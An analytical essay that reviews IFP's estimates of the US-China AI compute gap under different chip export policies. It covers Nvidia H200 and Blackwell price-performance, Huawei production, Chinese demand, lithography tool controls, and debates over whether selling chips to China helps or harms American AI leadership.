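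For training, IFP compared the chips in FP8 because it knew of no leading model trained in a way that used Blackwell's full FP4 speed. An H200 server does 44 percent as many FP8 calculations as a B300 server and rents for 55 percent of the price. Matching one B300 server therefore takes 2.25 H200 servers, which cost about 1.23 times as much and need 2.25 times the networking and 1.5 times the energy. With the same cost shares as before, the H200 cluster costs about 45 percent more. IFP rounds this to 50 percent and puts the H200's price-performance in training at 70 percent of the B300's. If American companies learn to train fully in FP4, that ratio drops to about 20 percent.

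IFP's figures also suggest that the H200 is only modestly better value than Huawei's 910C, offering about 16 percent more processing per dollar. The B30A would have offered 2.9 times as much as the 910C. The H200's main attraction is that Nvidia can make it in large numbers, although IFP adds that Huawei's chips are also less reliable and run on worse software.

### Nvidia's 30-fold claim

Nvidia advertised that Blackwell was 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. If that were true for ordinary use, selling China the H200 would be fairly harmless. IFP cut the figure down to about 1.7 in three steps:

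- It divided by 2 because Nvidia had run Blackwell in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, and companies weren't yet using Blackwell's FP4 speed at scale.
- It divided by 3.5 because Nvidia had tested a job that needs dozens of tightly linked chips. Blackwell systems link 72 chips at full speed and H200 systems only eight, so the H200s spent much of their time waiting for data.
- It divided by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper, and a buyer can get more of them for the same money.

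Multiplying 2 × 3.5 × 2.5 gives 17.5, and 30 divided by 17.5 is about 1.7.

The price adjustment is clearly right, and the FP4 adjustment was reasonable in December 2025, but the networking adjustment is weak. IFP justified it partly on the grounds that Nvidia once marketed Hopper switches that could link 256 chips, and that Chinese engineers might get H200s to work that way again. However, Nvidia no longer appears to sell such a system. Without the networking adjustment, Blackwell's advantage is 6-fold.

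IFP's better argument is that many jobs don't need such large groups of chips. When Nvidia compared the chips in FP8 without the large network, Blackwell was 4.3 times as fast, which is again 1.7 times after adjusting for price. But unnamed industry experts told IFP that the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar for large models that have to answer quickly. These are common commercial uses, so the range in IFP's summary, 1 to 5 times, is a better guide than 1.7.

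### From 31x to a range of 21x to 49x

The number formats also explain why the H200 report gives an advantage of 21x to 49x without sales, while the Blackwell report gave 31x. IFP didn't change its forecast of how many chips each country would make. The B300 scores 60,000 in FP4 but only 40,000 in FP8. Huawei's chips score the same in both formats, so in FP8 each one counts for 1.5 times as much relative to a B300, and the advantage falls from 31x to 21x.

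For the upper figure, IFP assumed that American companies could make full use of FP4, so it tripled the value of all Nvidia chips and about half of Google's. Those chips make up 70 percent of US production, so tripling their value multiplies the American total by 2.4 and raises the figure from 21x to roughly 49x.

The report contradicts itself on the results of unrestricted H200 sales. Its summary says the advantage would shrink to between 6.7x and 1.2x. The body gives one range of 4.0x to 1.3x and another of 6.7x to 2.1x, and says both assume American companies use FP4. The first PDF, the later PDF with named authors and the web version all contain these contradictory figures.

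The lower range must be the one without FP4. The formula above confirms this if China's money buys 70 percent as much compute as in the Blackwell cases and smugglers still bring in 4 percent of US chips. With the smallest sales, it gives about 4.0x without FP4 and 6.7x with it. With the largest sales and fixed supply, it gives about 1.25x without FP4 and just over 2.1x with it. The other mismatch is probably due to rounding, since a result near 1.25 can round to 1.2 or 1.3.

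### How much would China really buy?

Once sales are legal, the assumption that matters most is Chinese demand, and IFP had little evidence for it. The 26 percent in its cautious case was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, when the company was far smaller. The 45 percent comes from the chipmaking equipment industry, where Chinese companies stockpiled so much in 2024 that several foreign suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

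At the reported price of $22,500 per B30A, China would spend about $51 billion in a year in the cautious case. The extreme case is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. China would have to spend about $140 billion, close to what IFP expected Nvidia to earn from data-centre chips worldwide in 2025. Google and Amazon, which normally only rent out their chips, would also have to start selling them to China or build large data centres there.

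The cautious case was reasonable as an estimate of what Chinese companies wanted. For the H200, it comes to about 2 million chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than 2 million, and TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, or roughly 1.5 million chips at $30,000 each.

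But IFP assumed that Beijing would let companies buy the chips. It expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips to be short-lived or limited, and noted that there were none on the H200. In 2026 the Chinese government kept deliveries very low. ByteDance and Tencent had received 20,000 H200s by August. Adding these to the smuggling case lowers the advantage only from 11.7x to 11.5x. Exports up to the initial cap of about 900,000 would have lowered it to 7.6x.

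Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips mattered far more than the decision to sell the H200 at all, and these results support him. He thought that a couple of hundred thousand would leave the United States with a heavy advantage, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. Even if they replaced none, 200,000 H200s would reduce the advantage only to 10.4x.

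### One year's chips or all of them

IFP's 31x ratio covers only chips made in 2026, but companies also keep using older ones. The Blackwell report cites an estimate that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025.

IFP's figures imply that about 5.3 million B300-equivalents of American chips existed worldwide at the end of 2025. If US companies owned three quarters of them and China had a fifth as much compute as those companies, adding IFP's forecasts for 2026 gives a total US advantage at the end of that year of roughly 9.5x with no sales or smuggling, 7.4x with smuggling, and 4.4x if China bought B30As in the cautious case. In the extreme case, where China gets more of the year's new chips, the United States would still own 1.7 times as much compute as China overall.

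IFP could answer that older chips soon stop mattering. By its forecast, more than half of the world's Nvidia compute at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old. If large sales continued for several years, the ratio for total compute would move towards the yearly ratio. Still, a single year of sales would do less damage than the headline figures suggest.

### Who has used the figures

IFP's estimates are for newly made chips, which some readers have missed. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, applied them to "installed AI compute". He put the American lead at over 10x and said that unrestricted sales would reduce it to between 1.2x and 5x.

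IAPS made a different mistake when it equated the H200 export cap with two years of Chinese production. The IFP range it used for China covers only Huawei. IFP's figure for the whole country is equivalent to about 630,000 H200s a year, so the cap would equal a bit less than a year and a half of Chinese production.

Feith, a former National Security Council official, was more careful, naming Huawei and citing IFP. In his June 2026 Senate testimony, he compared IFP's forecast of 6.89 million for the United States with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, and said Huawei would make about 1 to 2 percent as much. By then the forecast was eight months old, and its Huawei numbers came from the same two conflicting estimates.

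## Would sales slow China's chip industry, and how much does computing power matter?

IFP's calculations assume that China makes the same number of chips whether or not Nvidia sells there. Supporters of sales disagree, because they think that each order Nvidia gets is one Huawei doesn't, and that a ban therefore leaves China with fewer chips now but a stronger chip industry later.

### The case for selling

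After President Trump allowed H200 sales, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that sales move money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, which spend it on developing their next chips. ITIF said sales also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers use. Switching takes time, so a company that has moved to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, may not want to move back. ITIF opposed the government's 25 percent charge on the sales because it takes money from the companies they are meant to help.

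*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, August 2025) notes that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its data-centre chips become nearly as good as Nvidia's, the article argues, customers there may decide to buy everything from Huawei.

Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, objects to the whole policy in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026). He argues that Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop using foreign chips, and that Washington is helping by cutting off companies that would happily buy American ones. He compares the chip rules to the limits on encryption exports that the United States dropped after businesses and civil society revolted. American companies went on to lead that market. He also denies that AI is a weapon or a race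 that anyone can win.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) summarises a similar argument from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American computing power.

The argument about research money is the weakest of these, at least for Nvidia. The earlier estimate of Chinese demand for H200s, $40 billion to $50 billion, is about a tenth of what Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in a year. If Nvidia can sell all its chips outside China, most of the money from Chinese sales wouldn't be extra income.

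### Do American chips replace Huawei's?

IFP argues that Huawei's factories can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei chips. Beijing can also guarantee buyers for Huawei by telling state bodies what to purchase and keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

IFP has been right about Beijing. In September 2025 China stopped its companies from buying Nvidia's H20. In 2026 the government told them to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. ITIF treats the September ban as proof that American controls had been giving China what it wanted. But Beijing imposed the ban after Washington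 had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, which suggests that Beijing will reserve a market for Huawei whatever Washington does. The United States can keep China dependent on American chips only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them.

The same restrictions kept out the large numbers of H200s that IFP had feared, so 2026 was not much of a test of the effects, good or bad, of large sales.

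A newer forecast from the American Enterprise Institute doesn't contradict IFP's claim about production. *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) forecast that China would be able to print "millions" of advanced processor dies in 2026, and put Huawei's target at 1.6 million. IFP instead measures production in B300-equivalents, and counts 2.9 million dies of Huawei's older 910B as 290,000 B300-equivalents, or 0.1 each. At that rate, Huawei's target is worth 160,000 B300-equivalents, the top of IFP's range for the company. The newest dies may be somewhat better than the 910B's, and actual output may differ from the target.

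Huawei may struggle to turn all those dies into finished chips. A 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million would make 800,000 chips, about three times as many as IFP thought China could equip with its own high-bandwidth memory.

Other figures make the Chinese industry look larger than it is. CSIS cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but their share can rise simply because Beijing keeps Nvidia out. CSIS also reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its own AI chips, which are supposedly comparable to the H20. But 100,000 H20s have about the same combined processing performance as 4,000 B300s.

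ITIF thinks comparisons of single chips underrate Huawei, which competes by linking many chips into large systems. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 910C chips to rival an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips, and the planned Atlas 950 would join 8,192 chips. Linking chips helps a customer who needs one very powerful machine, but it uses up chips faster, and Huawei is limited by its supply of chips. IFP adds that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much processing per watt as CloudMatrix, though that matters less in China, which has plenty of electricity.

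The case for selling is stronger over a longer period. Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes this year, the prospect of more customers could persuade it and its suppliers to build more factories. Output was already growing quickly. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would make 2.75 times as many Huawei dies at the end of 2026 as at the start. IFP replies that the Chinese government would pay for this growth even if US sales took those customers. CSIS estimates that $150 billion of public money has gone into the industry since 2014, which supports IFP's argument.

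CSIS says the controls helped China's chipmakers in a way that money couldn't, by making Chinese companies willing to use their chips. For decades these companies had been reluctant because foreign chips were better, but the controls made foreign supply unreliable. This is a real drawback of the policy, but new sales probably wouldn't reverse it, because buyers who have seen the US government ban the H20, allow it again and then charge for it have good reason to keep a second supplier.

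### Helping Huawei with its software

In a footnote to its H200 report, IFP concedes that a complete ban could also help Huawei improve its software. If Chinese AI companies can't get American chips, Beijing might give more Huawei chips to DeepSeek and other leading developers, which would be much better than government offices at finding and fixing the software's faults.

IFP replies that this is already happening. The Chinese government had made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia ones, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. IFP also argues that better software is of little use to Huawei if it can't make enough chips.

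The first reply is only partly convincing, because developers could still improve the software faster if they had to use it for everything. They have also made progress since. By February 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5, which Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes as similar to American models at coding and built entirely on domestic chips. IFP's second reply is better, but it makes the chip ban depend on controlling chipmaking machines.

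The November 2026 rule on renting may matter more here than the H200 decision. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad keep using CUDA, and those who lose access will have to find an alternative.

### Cutting off the machines instead

IFP would rather restrict Huawei's production than compete for its customers. In October 2025, it proposed that the United States and its allies stop all exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion tools to China.

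The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. Immersion tools use 193-nanometre light and a layer of water that sharpens the image. They can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC exposes the most important layers two, three or four times. This is slow and causes more defects. SMIC's most advanced process works well enough for Huawei, though the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that it costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent.

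When IFP wrote, existing rules covered most immersion tools, but ASML could still sell some older models to most Chinese buyers. Those models can make both Huawei-class processors and high-bandwidth memory. IFP thought China could not soon replace them because Chinese companies had no share of the market, and one analyst expected their share to stay near zero for ten years. ASML sold its first immersion tool in 2003, but TSMC did not begin making 7-nanometre chips, the class Huawei uses, until 2018.

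China may well be faster than ASML, since it is copying something that already exists and can hire people who have built it. But it had planned to make its own immersion tools before 2025, and in October 2025 its companies were reportedly still testing a prototype.

The number of lithography machines China already has is a bigger problem for IFP's proposal. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion tools China bought in 2024 could process several million wafers a year for 7-nanometre chips. A wafer holds dozens of AI processor dies, so even one usable die from each would be enough for Huawei's target. Many of these tools make other products, but lithography probably isn't limiting Huawei at the moment. A ban on new tools would therefore slow later growth more than it would cut current production.

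For this reason, the American Enterprise Institute also wants allied governments to stop ASML from servicing its tools in China. The tools need specialist maintenance about every six months. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, covers both sales and servicing and sets a period for talks with allies before Washington acts alone. These measures would be expensive for the Netherlands, because ASML earned nearly $12 billion in China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. The argument that exports pay for research is therefore much stronger for ASML than for Nvidia.

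IFP also wants companies that sell high-bandwidth memory to check more carefully that the buyer is a known, legitimate chipmaker. This proposal is easier to defend, because if China can make memory for only a third of Huawei's planned chips, stopping diverted Korean memory would have an immediate effect.

### Have the controls helped Chinese toolmakers?

There is decent evidence that the export controls have helped China's chipmaking equipment industry grow. CSIS reports that Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Their share reached 40 percent in equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, two steps in making chips.

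An earlier CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, is more sceptical. It points out that Beijing was already calling for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006 and set detailed targets for equipment in 2015. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though a little more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells without American controls to spur it on. The controls hurt Chinese toolmakers as well, by cutting them off from foreign parts and expertise.

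The sceptical paper mostly uses data up to 2023, so it misses the large rise in Chinese toolmakers' market share in 2025. Some of that rise may be misleading. Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled foreign machines, many of which were still uninstalled in 2024. Once they bought fewer foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers' share would have risen even if they sold no more than before.

The controls probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, but CSIS thinks the gains were probably in equipment for older kinds of chips. Those gains are weak evidence about immersion lithography, where IFP wants the ban. However, a total ban would force SMIC to help Chinese companies build immersion lithography tools. CSIS also mentions reports that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen has already built an extreme ultraviolet machine from old ASML parts.

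### Does more compute mean better AI?

These arguments matter only if more chips lead to better AI. IFP thinks more chips help in three ways. Developers can train larger models and test more research ideas. A country can support more leading AI companies. Companies can also serve more users or have their models reason longer on each task. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, and that better products bring in revenue to buy more chips.

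Chinese developers have done surprisingly well with less computing power. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that many Chinese models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have found ways for a model to keep track of long documents using less computation. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated China as equal to the G7 and its partners in AI models, though far behind in chips.

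More recent estimates show an American lead. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November 2026, estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead and had about seven times as much compute as China. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper end in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. He linked China's lag to export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

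If compute grows 2.3-fold a year, as IFP assumed for Nvidia's chips in 2026, a country with a seventh of America's compute is more than two years behind in chips. That is a much bigger gap than six to nine months of progress. Chinese developers have evidently made up most of the difference in other ways, so extra chips might improve their best models less than IFP's ratios suggest.

One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one good model and still lack the chips to serve millions of customers or run many experiments. Chinese companies also have less money. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend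 $650 billion in 2026.

ITIF claims that China has a surplus of compute, with about a quarter of the world's capacity compared with 44 percent for the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the reported orders for more than two million H200s. Chinese companies have also repeatedly named the shortage of AI chips as their biggest problem. The surplus is probably in data centres that lack the chips AI developers want.

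Others think the country whose AI is most widely used will benefit most, even if its models are slightly worse. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints and partly because Beijing wants them to. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. This complicates both sides' arguments, because controls on chips for China don't stop Chinese models from winning users abroad, and a country that buys American chips won't necessarily use American AI.

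### AI that builds AI

The February 2026 Brookings article supported H200 sales but conceded that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close, because a delay of a few years could give the United States a permanent lead. However, it argued that AI progress had "hit a wall" and that future gains would come from useful applications.

AI improved quickly over the rest of 2026, which proved the claim of a plateau wrong, and the argument in Washington is now about AI that does AI research. By the article's own reasoning, this weakens the case for selling chips to China. The article also argued that the controls hadn't stopped DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu from building good models, and that argument doesn't depend on a plateau.

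Rhodium Group's December paper describes the new dispute. AI companies already use AI to help develop their next models, and systems that build their successors without human help may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that whoever builds such systems first could gain a decisive lead, so the United States must use its advantage in compute now. They add that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang and his allies expect AI research by AI to be one more step in normal development.

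If AI does more of the research, compute should matter more than it has so far, and clever Chinese engineers could find it harder to make up for a shortage of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and explains that more chips would mean more AI systems doing research and running more experiments at once. IFP made the same point more briefly in December 2025.

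Rhodium Group compared two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. In the other, it stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies, counting what those companies rent.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
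|---|---|---|---|
| Rent compute to China through US companies | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Enforce strict controls | 12x | 17x | 5x |

If the critics are completely right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow fast, the United States would still have a 5x lead in 2030 with strict controls, the same as if it had rented out compute and Chinese chipmaking had grown slowly. It would also have a much larger lead in 2027, when supporters of controls think the lead might matter most. On these numbers, the critics' argument works only if the damage comes after 2030, or if lost sales and influence matter more than the lead in compute.

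The projections also support IFP's emphasis on equipment. Under strict controls, the projected lead is anywhere from 5x to 17x, depending on how much Chinese chipmaking grows.
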